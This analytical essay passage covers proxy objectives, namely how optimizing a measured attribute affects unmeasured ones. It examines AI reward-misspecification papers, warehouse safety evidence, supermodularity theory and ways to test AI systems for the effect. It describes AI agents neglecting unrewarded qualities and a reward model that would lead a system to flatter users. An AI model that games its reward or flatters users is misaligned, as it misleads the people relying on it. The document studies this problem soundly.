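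Another NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doubted both ideas. A robot that must hold unmeasured attributes constant may counteract changes it did not cause. For example, if the proxy omits a growing tree's height, the robot has to keep trimming the tree. Ranking attributes by sensitivity requires knowing the human's utility function, and a designer who knew it could simply give it to the robot. The second objection is more damaging, although a designer may be able to tell which attribute has become scarce without knowing the whole function.

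### When the proxy includes everything

A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute the human values but weigh the attributes differently than the human does. Such a proxy always leads the agent to the frontier, but any point on the frontier, however lopsided, is the single best state for some proxy of this kind. For a bounded feasible set, some such proxy can therefore reduce utility to η or less exactly when some point on the frontier has utility η or less.

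In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but it might still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers. The recommendation system can go wrong in the same way. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, the system ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for a total of about 10.3, compared with 14.1 when the designer left two attributes out.

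Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, and they acknowledge that this does not show how often training would produce one. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they do not assume that every attribute competes with every other. Whether a harmful proxy exists depends on the shape of the feasible set. If the set is a rectangle, all the attributes reach their maximum at the same corner, and maximizing any proxy that counts them all leads to that corner. Cross and colleagues call feasible sets that admit no harmful proxy "sturdy" and consider them unnatural, but they do not examine any real feasible set to check.

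### Inevitable neglect

The agents in these models pursue only the proxy. Wang and Huang still describe neglect as inevitable, although their agent also gives some weight to the principal's objective.

The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* qualities, which it produces separately and with diminishing returns. The principal gives quality *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. The evaluation covers only *K* of the qualities and gives each of those a weight *r*ᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weight were λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for an evaluated quality and only (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for an unevaluated one, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation influences the agent.

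The *distortion index* is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's. It equals 1 − λ for every unevaluated quality and is higher for every evaluated one. The agent therefore puts no more effort into any unevaluated quality than the principal would choose, and the work as a whole is worth less than it could be.

Suppose the principal values two qualities equally, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and only the first is evaluated. If λ = ½ and *r*₁ = *w*₁, the agent's weights are 1 and ½, and it divides its effort 80 to 20 instead of the ideal 50 to 50. This loses about 5 percent of the achievable value, far less than the collapse in Theorem 1. The agent also neglects the second quality only relative to the ideal. If its budget doubles, the effort on both qualities doubles, so a more capable agent does better on the unevaluated quality than a weaker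 one.

The index is practical because designers can often compute *r*ᵢ from the reward model, the program that scores an AI system's answers during training, and can ask experts for *w*ᵢ. If the people whose ratings trained the reward model find it hard to tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, the index will be higher for user satisfaction than for accuracy, and we should expect the system to flatter users. The qualities share one budget of effort, so only the relative sizes of their indices matter, and Wang and Huang go too far when they conclude that an index above 1 means too much effort. For example, with three equally valued qualities, square-root production, and indices of 1.5, 3 and 0.5, the first quality gets about 20 percent of the effort, although its ideal share is a third.

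Wang and Huang's claim that neglect is inevitable depends on the assumption that each quality has its own production function. They don't include this assumption among the axioms they think no alignment researcher could deny, such as that evaluation is incomplete and resources are finite, and people can easily deny it. They concede only near the end that the neglect is milder where qualities share effort, and they offer no proof for their view that some neglect always remains.

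The neglect is milder if, for example, the second kind of effort is careful reasoning, which improves coherence and adds equally to accuracy, and the evaluation covers only accuracy. The ideal share of effort for careful reasoning is then 80 percent, and the agent from the earlier example gives it 69 percent. Even an agent that cared only about the evaluation would give it half, compared with nothing under separate production. Coherence can also end up above its ideal level if an evaluation greatly overweights accuracy relative to brevity and coherence comes mostly from the work that makes answers accurate.

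Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion can grow without limit as an AI agent gains tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, because the agent has to pass results correctly from one to the other. The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities that is evaluated tends to zero.

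The arithmetic about coverage is right, but the conclusion does not follow from the model. The table covers the case where all pairs of tools interact, evaluators can check five qualities per tool, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example.

| Tools | Qualities | Evaluated | Value lost if λ = ½ | Value lost if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 3.5% | 69% |
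| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 90% |

When λ is ½, the loss eventually shrinks because the evaluated qualities become a negligible part of the work, and the agent divides its effort among all the others just as the principal would. The alarming result requires either an agent with almost no concern for the principal's goals or an evaluation that puts more and more weight on the few qualities it covers.

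Wang and Huang also reject evaluating the whole task with one overall score, arguing that a single number has only one dimension. But in their own model, the rewards for the *K* evaluated qualities also add up to a single number. The difficulty is getting the weights right, since a score that rises with every quality rewards every quality. For instance, a test of whether a finished program runs also penalizes most failures to pass results from one tool to the next.

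### Outputs that come together

A few AI models do build in links between attributes. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study systems that send different prompts to several copies of one model and combine the answers. An output is a list of amounts, one for each characteristic, with a budget that limits their sum. Further constraints represent what the model is able to produce. One of their examples has two undesirable characteristics, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a desirable one, *x*₃, with the constraint

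*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *x*₃.

The model cannot produce the bad characteristics without producing at least as much of the good one. The corresponding constraint function, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃, decreases as *x*₃ increases, which Theorem 1 does not allow.

Suppose the reward counts only *x*₁ and the budget is 2. If the budget were the only constraint, the agent would produce (2, 0, 0). The link between *x*₁ and *x*₃ makes it produce (1, 0, 1) instead, so half the budget goes to a characteristic that earns no reward. The two characteristics compete for the budget but complement each other in production, and here the complementarity keeps the agent from sacrificing *x*₃.

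Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also consider the reverse constraint, *x*₃ ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₂, under which the model cannot produce the good characteristic without some of the bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define attributes so that more is always better, so in their terms the unmeasured attribute would be the absence of the bad characteristic, which competes with the good one. Combining answers from copies of the model can get around this constraint. If one copy produces (1, 0, 1) and another (0, 1, 1), keeping only what they share leaves (0, 0, 1).

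They looked for such links in real models by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for lists of research papers. Papers on blockchain tend to also concern cryptography or distributed systems. The researchers asked for one list that excluded distributed systems and another that excluded cryptography, then kept the papers that appeared on both. About 67 percent of these papers were about blockchain and 22 percent about distributed systems. The closest result from a single prompt had the same share of blockchain papers, but 39 percent on distributed systems. Newer models gave broadly similar results. This is modest evidence, since the topics overlap partly by definition, but it does show that some characteristics of a model's output are hard to change one at a time with a prompt.

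### Which conclusions need competition

For every unmeasured attribute to fall to its lower bound, attributes must compete with one another at all of their levels. Theorem 2's guarantee that a low enough bound makes any proxy disastrous requires the same condition. The case for freezing unmeasured attributes also depends on competition. When better health would raise output, freezing health prevents an improvement that a robot seeking only output would have made.

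For a proxy to be harmful in the way Cross and colleagues describe, the attributes need to compete only along the frontier, and they may rise together everywhere else. The mildest conclusion, that an unmeasured attribute ends up below the level the principal would choose, requires competition only at the point where the agent stops. Complementarity up to that point limits the shortfall but does not prevent it.

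## How far usefulness protects an unmeasured attribute

A factory owner who cares only about profit still has a reason to keep workers healthy if healthy workers produce more, but only up to a point. A small example shows where that point is.

### A factory that needs healthy workers

Let *h* stand for the workers' health. Each unit of health adds 12 to the factory's revenue. Keeping health at level *h* costs *h*², so each further unit costs more than the last, as when the factory moves from cheap measures like clean water and a first-aid box to expensive ones like a shorter week and a resident doctor. Profit is therefore 12*h* − *h*². The workers also value health for its own sake, at 4 per unit, so total value is 16*h* − *h*².

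As health *h* increases, profit changes at a rate of 12 − 2*h*, which is positive below 6 and negative above it, so the *profit-maximizing level* of health is 6. Total value changes at a rate of 16 − 2*h*, so it is highest when health is 8.

| Health | Profit | Worth of health to the workers | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
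| 9 | 27 | 36 | 63 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The owner cares nothing for the workers but still raises their health from 2 to 6, which increases total value from 28 to 60. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes does not apply, because below 6, cutting health lowers profit instead of freeing resources to increase it.

Suppose instead that health starts at 9, perhaps because a union once won good conditions. The same owner, with the same goal and production process, cuts it to 6. Profit rises by 9, but the workers lose 12, so total value falls from 63 to 60. Total value is also 60 when health is 10, so the owner's move to 6 lowers total value if health starts between 6 and 10, and raises it if health starts below 6 or above 10. Above 10, the gain comes entirely from savings, and health still falls.

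The owner stops at a health level of 6 no matter how much the workers value their health. If each unit were worth 12 to them instead of 4, the best level would be 12, and stopping at 6 would lose 36 of total value instead of 4. Greater usefulness doesn't close the gap between the owner's choice and the best level. If each unit of health added 20 to revenue and were still worth 4 to the workers, the owner would go up to 10, but the best level would be 12.

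The example leaves out wages. Workers who can judge the conditions and choose between employers may accept lower pay in a healthier factory. If each unit of health saved the owner 4 in wages, the owner would choose 8. A fine of 4 for each unit of health lost would have the same effect. If workers can't see a risk or have nowhere else to go, they can't bargain over it, and the owner's calculation doesn't change.

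### Why the mutual gains run out

Below 6, profit and health can rise together, so the factory is not yet on the frontier. The owner keeps making profitable changes until none remains, including every change that would raise both. After that, any change that improves health must lower profit or, at best, leave it unchanged. On the frontier the two attributes compete by definition, even if they were complementary all the way there. A stronger optimizer finds more of the profitable changes, so it reaches the frontier sooner.

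Evidence from badly run factories is therefore easy to misread. A survey of factories with health between 2 and 6 would show that the healthier ones earn more, but raising health from 6 to 8 reduces profit from 36 to 32.

The argument shows only that the profit motive won't raise health above 6. It gives the owner no reason to go below 6 either, unless some new method makes output depend less on health. Raising health slightly above 6 costs the owner little, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. Going from 6 to 7 costs the owner 1 and gives the workers 4. Even a slight concern for the workers would therefore do some good, but an owner who counts only profit will keep health at 6.

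Amazon's internal research on warehouse injuries includes a plan that would have used up mutual gains in this way. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, describes Soteria, a project that began by looking for policies that would reduce injuries. Soteria's analysts estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a full-time worker 15 percent less likely to report an injury. They recommended offering more time off and continuing to pause discipline for slow work. Senior managers rejected both ideas and asked for recommendations that would not reduce productivity.

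The analysts then looked for the fastest pace that would keep injuries constant. They calculated that workers who pick items from shelves could go from 282 to 341 items an hour if Amazon made several other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600 percent in unpaid time off. The faster pace would have cancelled the safety gained from extra rest. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. The committee's staff worked from a small part of Amazon's records, so their account of the managers' motives may be incomplete.

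### Organizations with slack

Many real organizations are far inside the frontier, so a profit-seeker could do a good deal for workers before any trade-off begins. The 70-hour weeks at the munitions factories reduced shell output as well as harming workers' health. At a warehouse in Washington State in 2021, Amazon moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. According to the Senate HELP Committee, initial results showed half as many strain injuries. The picking rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for about three months, and the rate may have recovered for other reasons. Still, the change seems to have benefited both Amazon and its workers, and a company known for its efficiency had not already made it.

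In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon argues that speed and safety have improved together across its whole network. Deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023, while the US rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) fell by 28 percent. The company says it moved products closer to customers and removed steps from the supply chain, so nobody had to work faster. These changes are a plausible source of slack. Amazon's argument does not contradict Soteria, because a company can reduce injuries by redesigning its network and still cause additional injuries by raising the pace at each workstation.

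The amount of slack matters a great deal for a given firm's near future, but slack doesn't make it true in general that usefulness protects workers, because a more capable optimizer leaves less of it. A firm may also be far more generous than the profit-maximizing level, like the factory at 9, and a manager there who gets better at pursuing profit will make cuts.

### Evidence that well-being raises output

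The factory example assumes that output depends on health. The malaria experiment supported this for sugarcane cutters, and two later studies tested the related effects of comfort and mood.

Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2020), in *The Light and the Heat*, studied garment factories around Bangalore that replaced fluorescent lighting with LEDs, which give off much less heat. They matched each production line's daily output with weather records and used differences in when the factories changed their lights to estimate the effect. Output was flat up to a wet-bulb temperature (a reading that reflects humidity as well as heat) of about 19°C, then fell, and was about 13 percent lower on the hottest days, according to Ideas for India. The LEDs cooled the factory floor and raised output, mostly on hot days. According to a summary by the research network CEPR, the average factory gained about $7,500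 from higher productivity and $2,880 from lower power bills. An owner who counted only the electricity savings would have missed most of the benefit.

In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) studied 1,793 sales workers in 11 call centers of the British telecoms company BT. Every Thursday for six months, the workers received an email asking how happy they had felt that week and answered by clicking on one of five faces, most often the saddest.

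The researchers used the weather to estimate how happiness affects sales. Comparing each worker's happy and unhappy weeks would not isolate that effect, since good sales may cheer people up and a high volume of calls may wear them down. Each additional daily report of fog, rain or snow near a call center lowered happiness there by about 0.025 points and sales by about 0.6 percent. If bad weather affects sales only by making workers less happy, then a one-point rise in happiness increases sales by roughly a quarter (0.6 / 0.025 = 24 percent). Local weather should have little effect on the customers, because BT sends calls from all over the country to whichever center has staff available.

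The full estimate is 24.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 45. The published version of the study, which also uses differences in how many windows the call centers have, gives about 12 percent, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023). The effect was closer to 20 percent for complex sales, such as renegotiating a contract, and smaller for simple orders. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size is still uncertain.

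In the same data, workers' happiness was nearly 0.2 points lower in weeks when they answered twice as many calls. At 12 percent of sales per point, that drop would reduce sales by about 2 percent, and even at the earlier estimate by only about 5 percent. A manager who wanted only sales would therefore hold back for the sake of morale only if doubling the calls brought in very few extra sales. So a push for sales could make workers unhappier even though happiness helps to produce sales.

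Whether happiness helps also depends on what the employer measures. Bellet and colleagues cite a working paper by Coviello and others on American call centers, where workers in a better mood worked more slowly. A manager with a target for calls per hour would have less reason to value happiness than one with a target for sales.

Danish records show the damage from heavier workloads on a larger scale. Hummels, Munch and Xiang (2016), in *No Pain, No Gain*, linked manufacturing firms' sales to their employees' prescriptions and hospital stays, following each worker within the same job. When a firm's sales rose by 10 percent, its employees worked longer hours, and hospitalizations with diagnoses related to high workload rose by about 4 percent. Purchases of antidepressants and heart drugs rose by about half a percent. Earnings also rose, but the researchers estimated that worse health canceled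 nearly a quarter of the average worker's gain. Workers over 50 and those who already worked long hours suffered more.

### Fitness for work and freedom from pain

An employer who wants output has a reason to protect only the parts of health that affect the work. Suppose the factory can spend money separately on fitness for work, *f*, and on freedom from pain that doesn't slow anyone down, *p*. Profit is then 12*f* − *f*² − *p*², so the owner chooses *f* = 6 and *p* = 0. If the workers value each at 4 per unit, the best levels are 8 and 2, so the owner provides three-quarters of the best level of fitness and does nothing about the pain.

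The Bangalore factories had a threshold of this kind. Cooling the floor below about 19°C may have made it more pleasant, but it didn't raise output, so the owner had no production-related reason to pay for it.

*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) describes a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran that compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, which cause people to miss work. But they had 77 percent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which usually lead to lighter duties instead of absence. Robots had taken over the heavy lifting and long walks, but some workers reported that they now had to pick items two or three times as fast.

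Injuries that stop people working became rarer and injuries they can work through became more common, as the factory example predicts. Robots may simply be good at removing one hazard and bad at removing the other, so this doesn't prove that Amazon weighed the two kinds of injury differently. Amazon's own figures show a similar trend. From 2019 to 2023, its rate of injuries that kept people off work for at least a day fell by 75 percent, while its rate of all recordable injuries fell by 28 percent. Either safer work or moving more injured people to light duties would produce this difference.

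Strain that builds up slowly is the hardest case. Staff on Amazon's Project Elderwand estimated that pickers in robotic warehouses could handle 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift before the load on the lower back became excessive, but the average picker handled 2,398. They calculated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of strain injuries by 19 percent, and proposed software that would impose breaks on anyone who exceeded it. Amazon ran a small trial and then dropped the limit. The Senate HELP Committee attributes that decision to concern for productivity, whereas Amazon says the forced breaks did not work.

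It is also not settled how much harm the pace of work at Amazon does. A judge in Washington State ruled after six weeks of testimony that the state's regulator had not shown the pace to be hazardous. The Senate report's evidence that pace causes injuries comes largely from correlations within the company, which Amazon's economists dispute.

### Choosing healthy workers

An employer can get a healthier workforce without improving anyone's health. In the example, keeping a worker at health level 6 brings in 72 and costs 36, for a profit of 36. If the owner can instead spend 10 to find someone who will stay at 6 without any care, profit is 62. The factory's average health is just as high, but the person who needed care is somewhere else and no better off.

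Workplace wellness programs, which offer health checks and activities such as exercise classes, show how this could happen. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) ran a trial with nearly 5,000 employees of the University of Illinois, choosing at random who could join the program and how much money people received for taking part. Over 56 percent of those eligible joined. After a year, the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, health behaviors, productivity or employees' ratings of their own health. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out 83 percent of earlier findings on medical spending and absence.

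The program barely changed employees' health, so the trial could not measure how better health would affect output and doesn't show that health is useless to employers. It does show that an employer willing to pay for better employee health may not know how to improve it.

The people who joined the wellness program were already healthier and had lower medical costs in the year before it began. Jones and colleagues point out that such a program could therefore save an employer money by attracting and keeping staff with lower medical costs, even if it made nobody healthier. An employer who judged the program by comparing participants with nonparticipants would also credit it with benefits it had not produced.

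The dispute over Amazon's injuries involves a similar question about selection. When Soteria's analysts proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic container reached a worker, managers asked a second internal team to check the research. That team found that people who picked 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who picked 100. It suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty," and recommended against the trial of a slower pace. Amazon did not run the trial.

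The team could not follow individuals over time, and acknowledged in its report that some people might be slow because they were already hurt. If injury slows people down, reducing the pace could prevent some of the harm, but if some people are simply frail, an employer could lower its injury rate by hiring others. Amazon automatically warns the slowest five percent of workers in jobs such as picking, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. Under either explanation, that policy would tend to remove people who are injured or likely to be. An employer who wants only output will either treat an injured picker or hire a fit one, whichever costs less.

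## A formal test for whether attributes help each other

With two tasks, the sign of the cross-term *C*₁₂ determines whether a bonus for one lowers effort on the other. But most jobs have more than two parts, and many choices are discrete. A factory either opens a canteen or it doesn't, so there is no derivative to take. Economists have a test that covers any number of attributes and does not need calculus.

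### Increasing differences

Suppose a factory can run a 40-hour or a 50-hour week, with or without a canteen, and earns these profits.

| | No canteen | Canteen |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 20 | 21 |
| 50 hours | 24 | 28 |

Profit has *increasing differences* in two variables if the gain from raising one is never smaller when the other is higher. For example, the canteen adds 1 to profit in the short week and 4 in the long one. The test gives the same result whichever variable is raised. Here, the longer week adds 4 without the canteen and 7 with it.

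A function is *supermodular* if it has increasing differences in every pair of its variables, with the rest held fixed. For a smooth function *g*, this means that every cross-derivative ∂²*g*/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ is zero or positive. Unrelated attributes have a cross-derivative of zero, so they pass the test. The definition restricts only how the variables interact, so profit could be supermodular even if the canteen lost money in the short week.

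Whether production is supermodular is an empirical question. In *Production and Learning in Teams*, Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues (2024) estimated how workers' output depends on their coworkers' knowledge. They found a supermodular production function, so a worker's knowledge adds more to output when their coworkers are also knowledgeable.

The test also requires the available choices to form a *lattice*, a set that contains the join and meet of every two of its members. The *join* of two combinations has the higher value of each attribute, and the *meet* has the lower value of each. For example, the join of a 50-hour week without a canteen and a 40-hour week with one is a 50-hour week with a canteen. Any grid or rectangle is a lattice.

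### What a stronger incentive does

In *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978), the operations researcher Donald Topkis gave general conditions under which the best choice rises with an outside parameter. *Lecture 5*, from a University of Wisconsin economics course, gives a convenient version. Suppose the choices form a fixed lattice, and the agent's payoff is supermodular in them and has increasing differences in each choice and the parameter. Then, if there is a single best choice, no part of it falls when the parameter rises.

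To see why, suppose the parameter is a bonus for output. Under a weak bonus, the agent's best choice is an output of 3 and a health level of 5. Could its best choice under a stronger bonus be an output of 6 and a health level of 4?

Under the weak bonus, the agent preferred (3, 5) to (3, 4), which was also available, so raising health from 4 to 5 was worthwhile at an output of 3. Supermodularity implies that the same increase is worth at least as much at an output of 6. The stronger bonus pays only for output, so it does not change how the agent compares two levels of health at the same output. The agent therefore likes (6, 5) at least as much as (6, 4), so (6, 4) cannot be the single best choice.

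In general, let *x* be best under bonus α and *x*′ under a higher bonus α′, and write ∨ for the join and ∧ for the meet. Then

*g*(*x*∨*x*′, α′) − *g*(*x*′, α′) ≥ *g*(*x*∨*x*′, α) − *g*(*x*′, α) ≥ *g*(*x*, α) − *g*(*x*∧*x*′, α) ≥ 0.

The first step uses increasing differences between the choices and the bonus, the second uses supermodularity, and the third holds because *x* is best under α. So the join is at least as good as *x*′ under the higher bonus. If *x*′ is the only best choice under that bonus, it must equal the join, so none of its components is lower than in *x*.

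A bonus of α for each unit of attribute 1 adds α*x*₁ to the payoff. Raising α increases the return to attribute 1 and does not change the returns to the others, so the condition on the parameter always holds. If the rest of the payoff is supermodular and the choices form a lattice, a stronger incentive on one attribute does not lower any other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where only the cost of effort links the tasks, supermodularity requires *C*ᵢⱼ to be zero or negative for every pair.

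The guarantee that no other attribute falls is modest, because the others may not rise either. The factory owner who spent nothing on workers' freedom from pain would still spend nothing if the price of output doubled, because pain did not interact with output.

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced these conditions with weaker ones that depend only on which option the agent prefers, regardless of how much. If better health is worth having at low output, it must still be worth having at high output, but the gain may shrink, for example from 7 to 5. The weaker conditions are also necessary, because if a payoff violates them, some change in the available choices will move the agent's best choice in the wrong direction.

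A weaker condition is enough when a reward is introduced where there was none. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that only the payoff without the reward has to be supermodular, provided that the reward never falls when an attribute rises. For example, a shop might start paying its manager a bonus for sales, which both advertising and good service increase. The two may partly replace each other in attracting customers, so the payoff that includes the bonus need not be supermodular. Introducing the bonus still lowers neither advertising nor service if the manager's payoff without it is supermodular. The result does not cover a later doubling of the bonus.

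### When time runs out

A worker divides a shift between running a machine, for *x* hours, and maintaining it, for *y* hours. The worker earns a bonus of α for each hour of running and has a payoff of

α*x* + *y* + *xy* − *x*² − *y*².

The cross-derivative is 1, because a well-kept machine is easier to run. The tasks are therefore complementary however much of each the worker does. If the worker has plenty of time, raising the bonus from 1 to 4 triples the running time and doubles the maintenance, but a limit on total hours changes this result.

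| Limit on total hours | Running, α = 1 | Maintenance, α = 1 | Running, α = 4 | Maintenance, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With a limit of two hours, the same bonus halves maintenance, although the payoff function has not changed. The theorem does not apply because the choices no longer form a lattice. If *x* + *y* ≤ *B*, the worker can choose (*B*, 0) or (0, *B*), but the join of those two choices is (*B*, *B*), which takes twice the available time. A worker with no time left can do more of one task only by doing less of the other, however much the tasks help each other.

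A larger budget has a different effect from a larger bonus. Quah's (2003) *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions* studies consumers, whose budgets cause the same difficulty. It shows that if a consumer's utility is concave (roughly, has diminishing returns) as well as supermodular, a higher income at unchanged prices does not reduce demand for any good. The worker's payoff meets both conditions. With the bonus at 4, extending the limit from two hours to four raises running from 1.5 hours to 2.5 and maintenance from 0.5 to 1.5. So an agent may provide more of an unmeasured attribute when its resources grow and less when its incentives strengthen, though people might describe both changes as optimizing harder.

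The limit disappears if the agent can buy more of the scarce resource at a constant price. A firm that rents computing power can choose any combination it is willing to pay for, so its choices form a lattice, and the rent is a cost in its payoff. If the price rises with total use, doing more of one task makes the other more expensive, and this can outweigh the help the tasks give each other.

The theorem is therefore much more useful for analyzing an agent's choices than for analyzing the outcomes people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feasible sets, where every attribute uses up a shared budget, are not lattices once the frontier has more than one point. A closed and bounded set of outcomes that is a lattice forces no trade-offs, because all its attributes reach their maximum at one point, as in Cross and colleagues' rectangle.

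### A third task

Even with unlimited time, looking at tasks two at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a shop assistant sells (task 1), keeps the shop tidy (task 2) and handles private business (task 3). The second derivatives of the assistant's cost of effort are as follows.

| | Selling | Tidying | Private business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tidying | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Private business | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

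Selling and tidying have no direct link, but private business competes with both. If the shop raises the bonus for selling by one unit, the assistant at first sells one unit more. This makes private business harder, so the assistant cuts it by 0.5. That cut makes selling and tidying easier, and each rises by 0.25. Private business then falls by another 0.25, selling and tidying each rise by another 0.125, and the adjustments continue, with each round half the size of the one before.

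Over all the rounds, selling rises by 1.5 units, tidying rises by 0.5 and private business falls by 1. These changes are the first column of the inverse of the cost matrix. The bonus for selling therefore also makes the shop tidier, although nobody pays for tidying and it has no direct connection with selling.

We can use the theorem to predict the directions of these changes, but not their sizes, if we reverse the sign of the third task so that it measures private business avoided. Avoiding private business complements both selling and tidying, so the payoff becomes supermodular, and none of the three can fall when the bonus rises.

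This trick fails when all three tasks compete, since reversing any one of them leaves the other two in competition. The result then depends on the sizes of the interactions. If selling and tidying compete directly with a cross-term of 0.1, tidying still rises by about 0.28, because the time taken from private business outweighs the direct competition. With a cross-term of 0.4, tidying falls by about 0.28. Two tasks that directly help each other can also move in opposite directions because of how each interacts with a third.

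Studying one measured and one unmeasured attribute in isolation can therefore give the wrong sign. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of empirical research on complementarity in organizations, recommends studying more of a system's elements together instead of a selected few.

### Looking for complementarity in data

Researchers usually can't see a firm's payoff function, so they have to infer it from what firms choose and how well they perform. Much of this work concerns management practices, such as delegating decisions to middle managers and paying those managers by results. In *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, Masschelein and Moers (2020) write profit as a formula that includes the term β₁₂*x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the levels of the two practices. The coefficient β₁₂ is the cross-derivative, and the practices are complementary if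 it is positive.

One method is to test whether adoption of the two practices is correlated. A firm that has more of one complementary practice wants more of the other, so the two should appear together. But they can also appear together for other reasons. Suppose β₁₂ is zero, and each firm's best level of each practice is the sum of a shared influence, such as how unpredictable its market is, and a separate influence specific to that practice. If all these influences are independent and vary equally, the practices have a correlation of 0.5 even though neither helps the other. A shared influence that favors one practice and discourages the other can also hide a real complementarity.

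Researchers can control for the market's unpredictability if they have measured it. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) analyzes cases where firms gain different amounts from each practice for reasons researchers cannot observe. These differences can bias a test in a direction that depends on whether the practices are complementary and how the unobserved gains are correlated. Several common methods can err in the same direction, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

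Another method looks for productivity interactions by testing whether firms that combine the practices earn more than the separate effect of each would predict. This is closer to the definition of complementarity, but it depends on some firms choosing badly. If every firm had the best combination for its circumstances, the remaining differences in profit would come from those circumstances, and the data would include no poor combinations for comparison. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, makes the related point that it is hard to estimate what any one practice contributes when practices come in clusters.

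Masschelein and Moers cite Brynjolfsson and Milgrom (2012), in *Complementarity in Organizations*, for the point that real firms choose neither at random nor perfectly. To see how much this matters, they simulated samples of 300 firms. Each firm tried between 2 and 64 random combinations of practices and kept the one that earned the most, so firms with more tries came closer to their best choice. The productivity test reported too many complementarities that did not exist, however well the firms chose, and it missed more of the real ones as firms chose better. The correlated adoption test, with controls for the environment, was more reliable even when firms chose rather poorly. It also performed better when the data omitted an influence on both practices.

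The most convincing evidence comes from a variable that changes one practice and has no other connection with the gains from either. Economists call the second requirement an *exclusion restriction*. Athey and Stern show that with such variables, researchers can estimate the productivity effects and the firms' choices together and get a consistent test. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, used differences in income tax across Canadian regions. Where tax rates rise steeply with income, employees keep less of a large bonus, so performance pay is less attractive. If tax rates don't separately affect how firms delegate, a difference in delegation between high-tax and low-tax regions must come from the difference in pay. The data can't fully confirm that assumption. The British call-center study needed a similar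 assumption about the weather.

When no suitable outside variable exists, researchers can try to model the hidden differences explicitly. Perry, Moschini and Hennessy (2016) did this for farmers who plant herbicide-tolerant soybeans and plow less. The two practices may well be complementary, because the herbicide kills weeds that a farmer would otherwise plow under. But some farmers may adopt both because they are readier to try new methods. The model allows for both explanations and estimates how much each contributes.

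### Testing an AI system

A developer can test how an AI system treats unrewarded attributes by changing the reward directly, without relying on an outside change such as a new tax law. The basic experiment is to train several copies of the system, varying only the reward's weight on the measured attribute, such as sales, and record what happens to the other attributes. Each weight needs several training runs because random differences between runs can look like effects of the reward.

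Since only relative weights matter, the reward must also include something besides the measured attribute, perhaps a penalty for computation or a score for accuracy. The measures of the unrewarded attributes must stay out of the reward. There should be many of these measures, because the effect may operate through an unsuspected third attribute.

Comparing two weights is not enough to show whether attributes help each other. The worker with a three-hour limit does exactly one hour of maintenance at bonuses of 1 and 4, so a developer who compared only those two would conclude that the bonus has no effect on maintenance. In fact, maintenance rises to 1.33 hours at a bonus of 2, where the worker reaches the limit, and then declines to zero at a bonus of 10.

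If an unrewarded attribute falls, the developer can repeat the experiment with a larger computing budget. If the attribute no longer falls, as with the worker who has five hours, the attributes were competing only for the budget. If it still falls, they probably compete in some other way. To predict what the system will do in use, though, the developer needs the result for the budget the system will have then.

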